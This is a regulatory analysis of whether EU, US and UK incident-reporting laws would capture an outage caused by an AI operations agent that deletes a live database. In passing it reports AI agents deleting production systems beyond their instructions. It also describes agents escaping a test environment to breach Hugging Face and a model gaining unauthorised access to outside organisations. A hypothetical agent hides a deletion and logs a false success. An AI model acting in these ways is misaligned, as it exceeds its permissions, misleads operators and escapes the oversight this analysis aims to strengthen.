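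Neither company in the example is covered. But an exchange that ran a trading system on the failed database would have had to report the outage, because the regulation covers systems that others operate on a firm's behalf. The deadline depends on what the system's senior managers, or the people they designate, have reason to conclude. This is clearer than NIS2, which refers only to what the "entity" has detected. An alert that an agent recorded and closed by itself would probably not start the reporting period, although the exchange would then have to answer questions about its controls.

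### What investors must be told

Listed companies have a further duty under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which they announce important events between their regular reports. A company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The filing covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects. It goes to the SEC and is public at once, so investors see it too.

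The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, that jeopardises the company's systems or data. The wording resembles CIRCIA's, but the SEC gave it a broader meaning. When it adopted the rule in 2023, it said that an accidental occurrence is generally unauthorised, even if nobody acted maliciously. The same deletion could therefore be an incident for the SEC but not for CISA.

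Some doubt remains, because the SEC's example was an accident that exposed customer data to outsiders. An agent that deletes its operator's own data gives outsiders no access, and a company could argue that the deletion was authorised because the agent's permissions allowed it. That argument is hard to reconcile with the SEC's general statement, since nobody intended the deletion.

The example outage would probably not require disclosure to investors anyway. An event is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a loss of $300,000 is trivial for a large company. The provider might have to disclose the outage if it drove away major customers or showed that backups were unreliable. The bank would have to assess materiality itself, because the rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns.

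### The result for the example

| Rule | Who must report | First deadline | Who sees the report | Example outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Companies in 16 critical sectors | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA and other federal agencies | Probably no report from either company |
| Bank notification rule | Banks | 36 hours from determination | The bank's federal regulator | Arguable for the bank; provider not covered |
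| FCC outage rules | Phone companies | 2 hours from discovery, for most | FCC, Homeland Security, some other agencies | Neither covered; a phone company with these numbers would report |
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges and other market institutions | Immediately, then 24 hours in writing | SEC; affected participants get a separate notice | Neither covered |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies | 4 business days from finding it material | The public | An incident, but probably not material |

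No rule in the table clearly requires anyone to report the outage. The only likely report is a short notice from the bank, which may not know that an agent was involved. State data breach laws would not require a report either, since the agent exposed nobody's personal information.

The provider's second outage changes little. CIRCIA's proposed definition applies to each incident separately, with no equivalent of the EU rules on recurring incidents. The SEC's definition does include a series of related occurrences, and two deletions through the same uncorrected permission could qualify, but a combined loss of $550,000 would still be immaterial to a large company.

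### Objections to CIRCIA's scope, cost and overlap

Industry complains that CIRCIA covers too much. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule for "Critical Infrastructure" Entities* points to the wide range of companies the rule covers and to a trigger that includes any cyber incident that disrupts business. Mascellino reports that many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and less work.

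CISA's estimates of the scale cover the 11 years from 2023 to 2033, including time before any reports are due.

| | CISA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Companies and other bodies covered | 316,244 |
| Reports over the period | 210,525 |
| Cost to industry | $1.4 billion |
| Cost to the federal government | $1.2 billion |

The total comes to about $12,000 per report, but CISA expects companies to spend the most on learning the rule, then on preserving records, and then on reporting. Covering fewer companies would therefore probably save more than exempting some kinds of incident. The estimates also suggest that adding agent-caused outages would be fairly cheap for companies that already have to learn the rule, unless such outages are very common. The estimates date from 2024 and describe the proposed rule, so the final rule's figures may be quite different.

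Earlier in the process, some companies asked CISA to limit reporting to incidents that affect critical systems. The agency declined because a failure in a seemingly unimportant system can still do serious harm, and because companies would have to decide in advance which systems were critical. This reasoning applies well to agents. The PocketOS agent deleted the live database while working in a test environment, which few companies would list as critical.

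The other main objection is that the rules overlap. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has held three expert panels on the problem. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that participants at the latest panel again said a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. It also reports that energy and water operators raised the same problem at CISA's 2026 town halls.

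National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The statute limits how far the rule can change. The law firm Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) explains that the statute fixes the deadlines of 72 and 24 hours but leaves important details of scope to CISA. The agency can raise the threshold for a substantial incident but cannot set it below the statutory minimum.

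The proposal's main remedy for overlap is to excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency. The two agencies would need a formal agreement, and the other report would have to contain substantially similar information and arrive in time. A report under the bank rule would arrive in time but probably lack the required information, since a phone call saying that payments are down contains little of what CISA wants to know. For these reports to qualify, bank regulators would have to ask for more detail, and they could then add a question about agents. Such an agreement would not help the cloud provider, which has no report to share.

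## Working out who in the chain must report

The cloud provider in the example probably has no duty to report the first outage to an authority in either the EU or the United States, although its engineers know that an agent deleted the environment. The bank has to report in the EU, but it knows only that its payments failed. The AI developer may first hear about the outage from the press. Whether a regulator learns about the agent therefore depends largely on what these companies are required to tell one another.

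| Who tells whom | Duty under NIS2 or DORA after the first outage | Must the message mention the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider to its national authority | Probably none | No message |
| Cloud provider to its customers in general | Probably none | No message |
| Cloud provider to the bank | Help with the incident, under their contract | Only if the contract says so |
| Bank to its financial supervisor | Three reports | Only if the bank knows |
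| Bank to its clients | A notice, if the outage affects their financial interests | No |
| Cloud provider to the AI developer | None | No message |

The fact that an agent was involved is most likely to drop out between the provider and the bank.

### What the provider owes its customers in the EU

The NIS2 duty to notify users covers only significant incidents, so a provider whose outage falls below the reporting thresholds does not have to tell its users either. In the example, NIS2 would not entitle the 16,000 users to an explanation of why their databases had stopped working.

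If the two outages count together as one significant incident, the provider might have to notify customers about the first outage four months after it ended, too late to help them limit the damage.

Under Article 30 of DORA, a bank's contract with an IT supplier must oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, either free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also tell the bank about developments that could seriously affect its ability to deliver.

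Article 30 does not specify what the supplier must say about the cause. The supplier could restore the database, give the bank the start and end times, and attribute the outage to "an operational error during fault repair". That would be accurate, and the bank could copy it into its final report in good faith. A bank can prevent this with a clause requiring the supplier to state whether an AI agent issued the command and what permissions it had. A large bank could probably negotiate such a clause, but a small payment firm that buys cloud services on standard terms probably could not.

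The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs) also oversee some suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 IT suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each of these suppliers answers to one of the three agencies, which can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. The agency also assesses whether the supplier promptly reports serious incidents to its financial customers.

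Designation lets the overseer ask a supplier for information that no reporting form covers, but it does not require the supplier to file incident reports as banks must. If the provider in the example were designated, the overseer could request details of every outage in the past year in which an agent had changed a live system. That request would reveal both outages in the example.

### Notices to banks in the United States

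The US rule that gives banks 36 hours to notify their regulator also requires their suppliers to notify the banks (OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers*, 2021). A supplier must notify each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, its services for four hours or more. The duty applies to services covered by the Bank Service Company Act, which lets regulators examine banks' suppliers. A cloud database that supports payments probably qualifies.

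Under the rule's text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the four hours apply to the services provided to each bank. The provider's outage lasted 13 hours, but the bank's payments failed for only two and a half. If the bank restored payments by switching to a backup while its database stayed down, the provider owes it a notice. If the provider restored the bank's database after two and a half hours, the disruption was too short to require a notice by its length alone. Even then, the provider may have owed a notice an hour into the outage, when it had no estimated recovery time and could reasonably expect a long outage.

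The regulators split the duty between supplier and bank because a supplier may not know how badly an incident has affected a particular bank. The supplier reports the disruption, and the bank decides whether to tell its regulator. This works well for measuring effects but less well for identifying causes, because a short email saying that the service is down satisfies the rule. The regulators first proposed that suppliers contact two people at each bank, but the final version requires only one contact.

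The FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021), a letter summarising the rule, notes an exemption for scheduled maintenance. An agent that caused an outage during a maintenance window would therefore raise the same question as under NIS2.

### Notices to US federal agencies

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is replacing its incident rules. *Incident Communication*, which contains the older procedures, requires a provider to report any suspected or confirmed loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability within one hour of identifying it. If a federal agency had been among the 16,000 users, the loss of availability alone would have made the example outage reportable.

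The new rules are narrower. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* limits mandatory reports to incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. An agent outage that shut down an agency's servers for a day without exposing or altering its data would not have to be reported.

The answer probably changes because the agent in the example deleted data. FedRAMP takes its definition of an incident from a federal statute that defines integrity as protection against the improper modification *or destruction* of information. Deleting an agency's live database seems to count as such destruction, even if the provider later restores every record. The statute also counts a breach of security policies or procedures as an incident, which CIRCIA does not. An agent that broke a written ban on deleting live systems would therefore cause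 an incident under the statute, however one interprets "without lawful authority".

Deadlines depend on how sensitive the certified service is. For the more serious incidents, the provider must send its first report within 6 hours for a low-impact service, 1 hour for a moderate-impact one and 15 minutes for a high-impact one. A 13-hour outage would probably count as serious, because the "narrow" category covers only interruptions of less than 12 hours.

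These deadlines are looser than they look because the time starts only when the provider finishes evaluating whether it must report. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) accepts that a provider could regularly wait days before this evaluation without breaking the rules. But the report must include a timeline, so the agency would see the delay.

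The same notice describes extreme incidents that should happen about as often as a hundred-year flood. Its examples are someone using administrator accounts to destroy a service from within and, in 2026, an AI agent with "far too many permissions" and too little oversight. Even so, the required reports include a field for the root cause but none for an agent's involvement.

FedRAMP has also stopped expecting providers to report incidents involving agencies to CISA. Each agency now reports them itself, because the provider cannot know how much a loss matters to the agency's work. Stolen files, for example, might be highly sensitive or already public. That is a good reason to let the agency describe the effect, but it adds another step at which information about the cause can be lost. CISA will learn that an AI agent was involved only if the provider told the agency and the agency passed it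 on.

The new rules already apply to providers seeking FedRAMP's newer "20x" certifications. Most existing certificate holders must follow them from January 2027, with some time to adapt.

### The UK's two routes

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give customers a clearer right to information than NIS2 does. The Bill is not yet law, and the House of Lords is due to consider further amendments on 7 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Companies would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both.

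After the fuller report, cloud providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed, send them the relevant details and keep them informed. In the example, this notice could reach the bank almost three days after its payments had resumed. That would be too late to help much in the emergency, but the notice could still help the bank explain the cause to its own regulator.

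According to Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the Bill's reporting duty would cover medium and large managed service providers, and data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Whether the example outage would be reportable depends on how regulators interpret "significant". Business Quarter notes that the duty would extend to serious breaches of a system's security that had not yet disrupted a service. That might include an agent obtaining a powerful credential nobody meant it to have, even if an engineer stopped it before it did any damage.

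The government also wants to use the Bill to learn more about AI failures. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, called for preparations for serious incidents in which agents "act beyond their instructions" and announced a specialist team to respond to major ones. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

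Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause is much broader and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If so, officials could question the developer of a model that had failed at a British cloud provider, even if the developer had no other duty to report. It is unclear whether an agent's unintentional error would count as a "cyber security incident" for this purpose, and the later regulations may have to settle that.

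Finance has separate rules. Since January 2025, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have required any supplier that the Treasury designates as critical to the sector to report serious incidents directly to them and to the financial firms that use the affected service. The supplier sends an outline first and adds detail as it investigates. This fixes the weakness in the EU arrangement, because the regulators hear from the company that holds the logs. However, the rules cover only designated suppliers, and a mid-sized database provider with 400,000 users may never be important enough for the Treasury to designate.

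### What providers publish voluntarily

After a large outage, providers often publish far more about the cause than these laws require them to tell customers. In its public summary of the October 2025 AWS outage, Amazon explains that two copies of a program were updating domain name records. The slower copy replaced a new set of records with an old one, and the other copy then deleted the old set as outdated. This left a major database service with an empty address record, which the automation could not repair. Amazon also gives the times of each stage and says it switched the automation off worldwide while it fixed the fault.

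An engineer at another company could learn a lot from this summary, but a regulator would not learn how many customers lost service, what the outage cost or why the slower copy had fallen behind. The regulator would need the first two facts to apply the NIS2 thresholds.

Amazon also decides which outages to explain, and it published no comparable account of the Kiro disruption. Companies are most likely to publish voluntarily after a large outage that customers have already noticed, and least likely to when the outage is small and the cause is embarrassing, as in the example.

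Status pages, on which providers show whether their services are working, are more regular but contain less information. An early version of the new US rules, FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures* (2026), proposed public pages covering at least the past 30 days. FedRAMP later limited required sharing to parties that need the data, partly because in some services only the customer can tell whether its own copy of the service is down. Even a complete status page would show that the outage lasted 13 hours but not that an AI agent was involved.

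### When the agent belongs to another company

The example is relatively simple because the provider runs its own agent. Suppose instead that the bank runs an agent in the provider's cloud, and the agent deletes the bank's database. The provider sees a valid command from a customer's account, as Railway presumably did in the PocketOS case. Its service has worked as intended, so it has nothing to report. The bank must report under DORA if enough payments fail, and it can identify the cause because it has the agent's log.

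This fails if the customer is outside the regulated sectors, because then nobody has to report. It also fails if the customer's agent harms other customers. An agent that floods a shared database service with requests could slow it for 6% of users, and the provider would have to report that under NIS2. The provider could identify the account, but it would have to ask the customer whether an agent, a script or a person was using it, and NIS2 does not oblige the customer to answer.

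Knowledge of what happened is split further when a software supplier sells the agent. The supplier may run the agent on its own servers, using the operator's credentials and a third company's model. In that case, the supplier has the agent's instructions and written reasoning, while the operator has the record of what changed.

NIS2 may cover such a supplier as a managed service provider, a company that manages or maintains its customers' IT systems. The European Commission's thresholds for managed services closely match those for cloud services, but they mostly measure whether the managed service itself is available, and an agent that deletes a customer's data while running normally is fully available. The test for compromised data could apply, but only if the deletion affected more than 5% of the supplier's users. A supplier with 100 customers of equal size would have no duty to report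 if its agent wiped the databases of two of them.

The duty to report would therefore fall on the operators that lost service, and they would need the supplier's help to explain what happened. The Commission expects companies to put adequate security clauses in contracts with their direct suppliers, and it would be sensible to include one requiring suppliers to hand over an agent's logs after an outage. The UK Bill offers another solution. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) lists designated critical suppliers among the companies the Bill would newly cover, and a firm whose agent maintained systems at dozens of hospitals would be a natural candidate for designation.

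The hardest case involves agents from several firms. Suppose a monitoring company's agent wrongly reports that a bank's database is failing. The bank's agent moves payments to a backup. The cloud provider's agent then finds the original database idle and shuts it down to free capacity. The backup is too small to handle the payments, and they stop because the original database is no longer available.

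Each agent responded sensibly to what it could observe. The monitoring company recorded the false alarm, the bank recorded the switch, and the provider recorded the shutdown, but none of them can reconstruct the whole sequence from its own logs. Only the bank would clearly have to report the outage, and it might in good faith blame its undersized backup.

Such failures may also take longer to notice. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that unintended consequences may go uncorrected for longer when people oversee agents less. To find the cause, someone would have to compare all three logs before they expired. The bank could ask both suppliers for help under its DORA contracts, but it would first have to suspect that their agents were involved.

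### Choosing who carries the duty

A law could require the operator, the cloud provider, the AI developer or all three together to report an agent's role in an outage, and each choice would encourage different behaviour.

| Who must report | What it knows best | What the duty encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The commands, the permissions and the harm to users | Tighter permissions and better logs | It may prefer not to find out that an agent was involved |
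| Cloud provider, when a customer runs the agent | Which account sent the command | Confirmation steps before destructive commands | It cannot easily tell an agent from a person |
| AI developer | How the model behaves across many customers | Fixes for recurring faults | It may never hear about the outage |
| All of them jointly | Each has part of the story | Faster sharing of information | Each may wait for another to report |

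The case for putting more of the burden on developers comes mainly from debates about liability. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that AI developers are too free to pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems. It argues that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm. This is a strong argument for making developers liable but a weaker one for making them report outages, because a developer cannot report an outage it has not heard about. A duty to report only known outages could even encourage developers to keep fewer logs.

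The operator usually learns of the outage first and controls much of the risk. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the effects of agents depend on their access and the controls around them, as well as on what the model can do. In the example, the operator could have prevented the outage by withholding permission to delete live systems. Having to explain that permission to a regulator would give the operator a good reason to reconsider it.

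An operator with poor logs might still avoid the duty to report by saying it did not know whether an agent had acted. The law could let operators answer "unknown" but require them to explain why. That answer would embarrass a cloud provider that runs its own agents, so the provider would have a reason to give each agent separate credentials.

Liability could have the opposite effect. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the British government will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. If software suppliers had to pay for damage done by their agents, they would build the agents more carefully but might also give customers more guarded answers.

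The most workable arrangement is probably to make the operator report and require the other companies to answer its questions. DORA already works roughly this way between banks and their suppliers, although it leaves the details to contracts. A general rule could require suppliers to preserve an agent's logs and to tell the operator within two days whether the agent had acted. A bank would then have the answer in time for its intermediate report. A developer might need longer to explain why its model deleted something, so that explanation could wait for the final report.

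## Checking the laws written for AI

The general rules do not require the cloud provider to report the first example outage, and they rarely require companies to disclose whether an AI agent was involved. The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed an AI law with a similar duty. None of these laws would require a report of the example outage, mostly because they require reports only for much more serious harm.

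### The AI Act's two duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the company that makes a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. High-risk systems are those with uses the Act considers dangerous enough to need special controls. The Act calls the maker the system's "provider", a term unrelated to cloud services. The cloud provider in the example is the maker if it built its own agent around another company's model, but if it bought the agent, the vendor is the maker.

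Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that agents run on. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these developers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Both duties depend on the same definition. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets it out, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

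- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The maker of a high-risk AI system | The developer of one of the most powerful general-purpose models |
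| Who receives the report | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Start | Probably 2 December 2027 for systems like the one in the example | Already in force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

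The deadlines in Article 73 are the latest dates by which a report is due. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies, explains that the maker of an AI system must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm. The maker can send an incomplete report first.

The voluntary code is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, a developer that has signed the code must follow its first report with updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. These details are much closer to what a regulator would need after an agent-caused outage than anything on the NIS2 or DORA forms. Signatories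 must also give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents to them. The cloud provider could use it to tell the developer about the deletion, but is not required to.

### The postponement and the missing final guidance

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a September 2025 notice accompanying draft guidance on Article 73, gave August 2026 as the start date. The EU has since moved the main deadline for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

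The effect of this postponement on Article 73 is less obvious, because the article is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems. But only makers of high-risk systems have to report, and the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A maker therefore probably has no reports to file under Article 73 before those rules apply in December 2027. Organisations that use such systems have a related duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights, which starts on the same day, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

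The Commission does not appear to have published the final guidance, which the law firm Latham & Watkins had expected to apply from August 2026. The delay gives the Commission time to improve the draft but leaves companies without an official interpretation of the terms that matter most for outages.

### Whether an operations agent is high-risk

Even after December 2027, the agent in the example would probably fall outside Article 73. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Under the text adopted in 2024, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Someone could argue that an agent able to delete thousands of customers' databases meets this definition because its failure endangers property.

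The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure can function without. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that clears faults and restarts databases helps run the service but doesn't protect anyone from physical danger. The same agent could become high-risk, without any change to the model, if the provider put it in charge of the fire alarms.

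Makers also have some control over the classification, because it depends on the use they intend. A vendor can sell an agent for "general cloud operations" and tell customers not to use it for safety functions.

If the agent did count as high-risk, the cloud provider could still be exempt from reporting the outage. Under Article 73, makers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. NIS2 is an obvious candidate, although the Commission was still asking for examples of how the regimes fit together when it published the draft guidance. If NIS2 qualifies, the AI Act would leave reporting of the outage to NIS2, and the outage falls below NIS2's thresholds.

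The exception avoids duplicate reports when both laws cover an incident. It works badly when the incident is too small to report under NIS2, because NIS2, unlike the AI Act, is not designed to collect information about AI failures.

### Whether a repaired outage can be irreversible

Article 55 does not depend on whether the agent is high-risk, so the developer of the model inside the agent could have a duty to report even though the cloud provider has none. The duty would apply only if the outage counted as a serious incident, and the only plausible grounds for that are disruption of critical infrastructure and harm to property.

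A 13-hour loss of a database service that banks rely on is arguably a serious disruption, but it is hard to call it irreversible, because the provider restored the data and the service. The more natural reading of "irreversible" is that the infrastructure, or something essential to it, cannot return to its earlier state. If lost hours and late payments were enough to make a disruption irreversible, every outage would qualify.

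On that reading, whether an incident is reportable depends mainly on the backups. If they had failed and the customers' data had been lost for good, the same command from the same agent might have led to a reportable incident. In the July 2026 case that Antipov describes, backups restored only part of the data and the rest was lost irreversibly, but nothing suggests that the database was critical infrastructure. At PocketOS, the loss looked permanent until Railway recovered the data. A regulator that wants to know how agents fail would have learned much the same from each of these cases.

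Unlike NIS2, the Act also excludes harm that an incident could have caused but did not, so the early risk of permanent data loss would not count.

Harm to property is also a poor fit. The draft guidance lists the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage as factors, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Losing data that is restored within a day would be far from permanent damage. The provider's EUR 300,000 loss is purely financial, and the Act does not list such losses.

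### A broad test of causation

The AI Act's test of causation is easier to meet than its test of harm. Taylor Wessing explains that the reporting deadlines start when the maker becomes aware of a possible serious incident and establishes a causal link to its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the example, a log entry showing that the agent's account issued the delete command would be enough, even if the maker did not yet understand why the agent issued it.

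Because the definition includes indirect causes, a company could not avoid reporting by blaming a human mistake. Amazon blamed the Kiro disruption on an engineer's excessive permissions. If the harm had been grave enough, that explanation would not have exempted Amazon from reporting, because the agent's reported choice to delete the environment would still have contributed. The causal test would even cover the incident at Amazon's retail business in which an engineer followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice, because that advice indirectly led to the incident.

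After reporting, the maker must investigate, and it must not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later evaluation of the causes. This could be awkward during an outage, when engineers want to change the agent's instructions immediately to prevent another one. A company would be wise to save a copy of the agent's settings and logs before making changes.

### Incidents involving several agents

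The test works less well when no single system is responsible. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that the draft guidance has a loophole because it focuses on one agent and one occurrence and assumes each incident has one AI cause. Serious harm can also build up through interactions between systems.

In the earlier example, a bank's payments stop after a monitoring company's agent raises a false alarm and two other companies' agents respond to what they observe. Even if the consequences were grave enough to count and all the agents were high-risk, the authority might receive no report. The maker of the monitoring agent would see a false alarm that harmed nobody by itself, and the other makers would see agents that responded correctly to the information they had. Each could conclude in good faith that the cause lay elsewhere.

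The statute allows a better result because its definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning", so an agent that worked as designed can still be part of a serious incident, and "indirectly" is broad enough to include each of the three. The Commission could therefore close much of the loophole in the final guidance by telling makers to report when their system contributed to the harm, even if it was not the main cause. A maker that sees only its own logs and has no reason to suspect a link would be harder to help.

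The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also weak on repeated failures, because it depends on what a particular incident led to. NIS2 and DORA can combine small incidents with the same apparent root cause. Under the AI Act, an agent could delete a live system every month without causing a serious incident, as long as the backups worked each time.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define this term in the same words, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The deadlines in the table come from Fischer and Presta.

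| | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Already in force |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have used deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must also have done so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

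The example outage falls far short of this. Nobody was hurt, and it would take more than 3,000 outages of the same cost to reach $1 billion. The cloud provider also has no duty under these laws unless it develops frontier models itself. An agent that deleted the environment and then recorded a successful restart would have misled its operator, but the law covers deception of the developer.

Changing some of the facts shows how far the example is from each law.

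| Change to the first outage | AI developer's duty under the EU's Article 55 | AI developer's duty under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| None | No report | No report |
| The backups fail and customers' data is lost permanently | Arguable: serious and irreversible disruption | No report |
| A hospital loses access to patient records and a patient is seriously injured | Probably a report | Arguable: depends on whether the developer "lost control" of the model |
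| The agent hides the deletion from the cloud provider | No report | No report, unless the cloud provider is also the developer and the risk of catastrophe is materially greater |

Each of these answers depends on the developer learning about the outage. The developer may not hear of it, particularly if the cloud provider attributes the outage to its own faulty permissions.

Arnold and Llerena object that such laws require a company to answer difficult questions before it reports, although the reports are supposed to provide the information needed to answer them. For example, it may take an investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive. They would have companies report anything likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected events and failures of safeguards. An agent deleting a live system while fixing a routine fault could qualify.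 But "unexpected" is also a matter of judgement, and a company used to its agents' mistakes might no longer find them surprising.

An authority would in any case learn little from a report under the state laws. Arnold and Llerena note that the laws require not much more than the date and a short summary. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. If a model's inputs and outputs are deleted after 30 days, a California developer could report on time and have only about two weeks left to save them.

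### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence of how these duties work in practice is a security breach in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its agents' role five days later. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office.

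According to GovAI, California received no mandatory report because state officials said the incident did not meet the threshold. Arnold and Llerena had been unsure whether it did. They thought the agents had arguably used deception in a test that was arguably not designed to provoke it, but they doubted that the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the EU is still disputed. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption covers this kind of testing and that Article 55 concerns models on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees that the Act does not apply to testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU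 AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny also relays a Commission official's remarks to Euronews. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption's wording partly supports this, since it does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026). But OpenAI had not set out to run a real-world test, so the wording does not settle the matter. The Commission's position is stronger as policy, because testing is usually exempted on the grounds that it stays inside the laboratory, and this test did not.

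This part of the dispute would not affect the example outage, where an agent was doing ordinary work for a paying customer's supplier. But the outage would be affected by the other part, which is about what counts as a "serious incident". Fischer and Presta observe that the Hugging Face incident led to no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so it arguably did not qualify. The Commission has said in guidelines that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but these are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

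The case for mandatory reporting is weaker for an outage caused by an agent's mistake than for a breach, because the Commission's guidelines on breaches do not cover such outages. Under the Code of Practice, a cybersecurity breach has its own five-day deadline, while an outage must qualify as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is difficult because the disruption must be "irreversible".

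### How the AI Office responded

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of the most powerful models additional questions about Article 55, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

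By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests covering security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as an investigation of both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

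In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's summary. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the AI Office did not think the existing reports had given it a full count.

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, such a request is the mildest of the AI Office's three enforcement powers over model developers, but a company that ignores it or supplies misleading information can be fined. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

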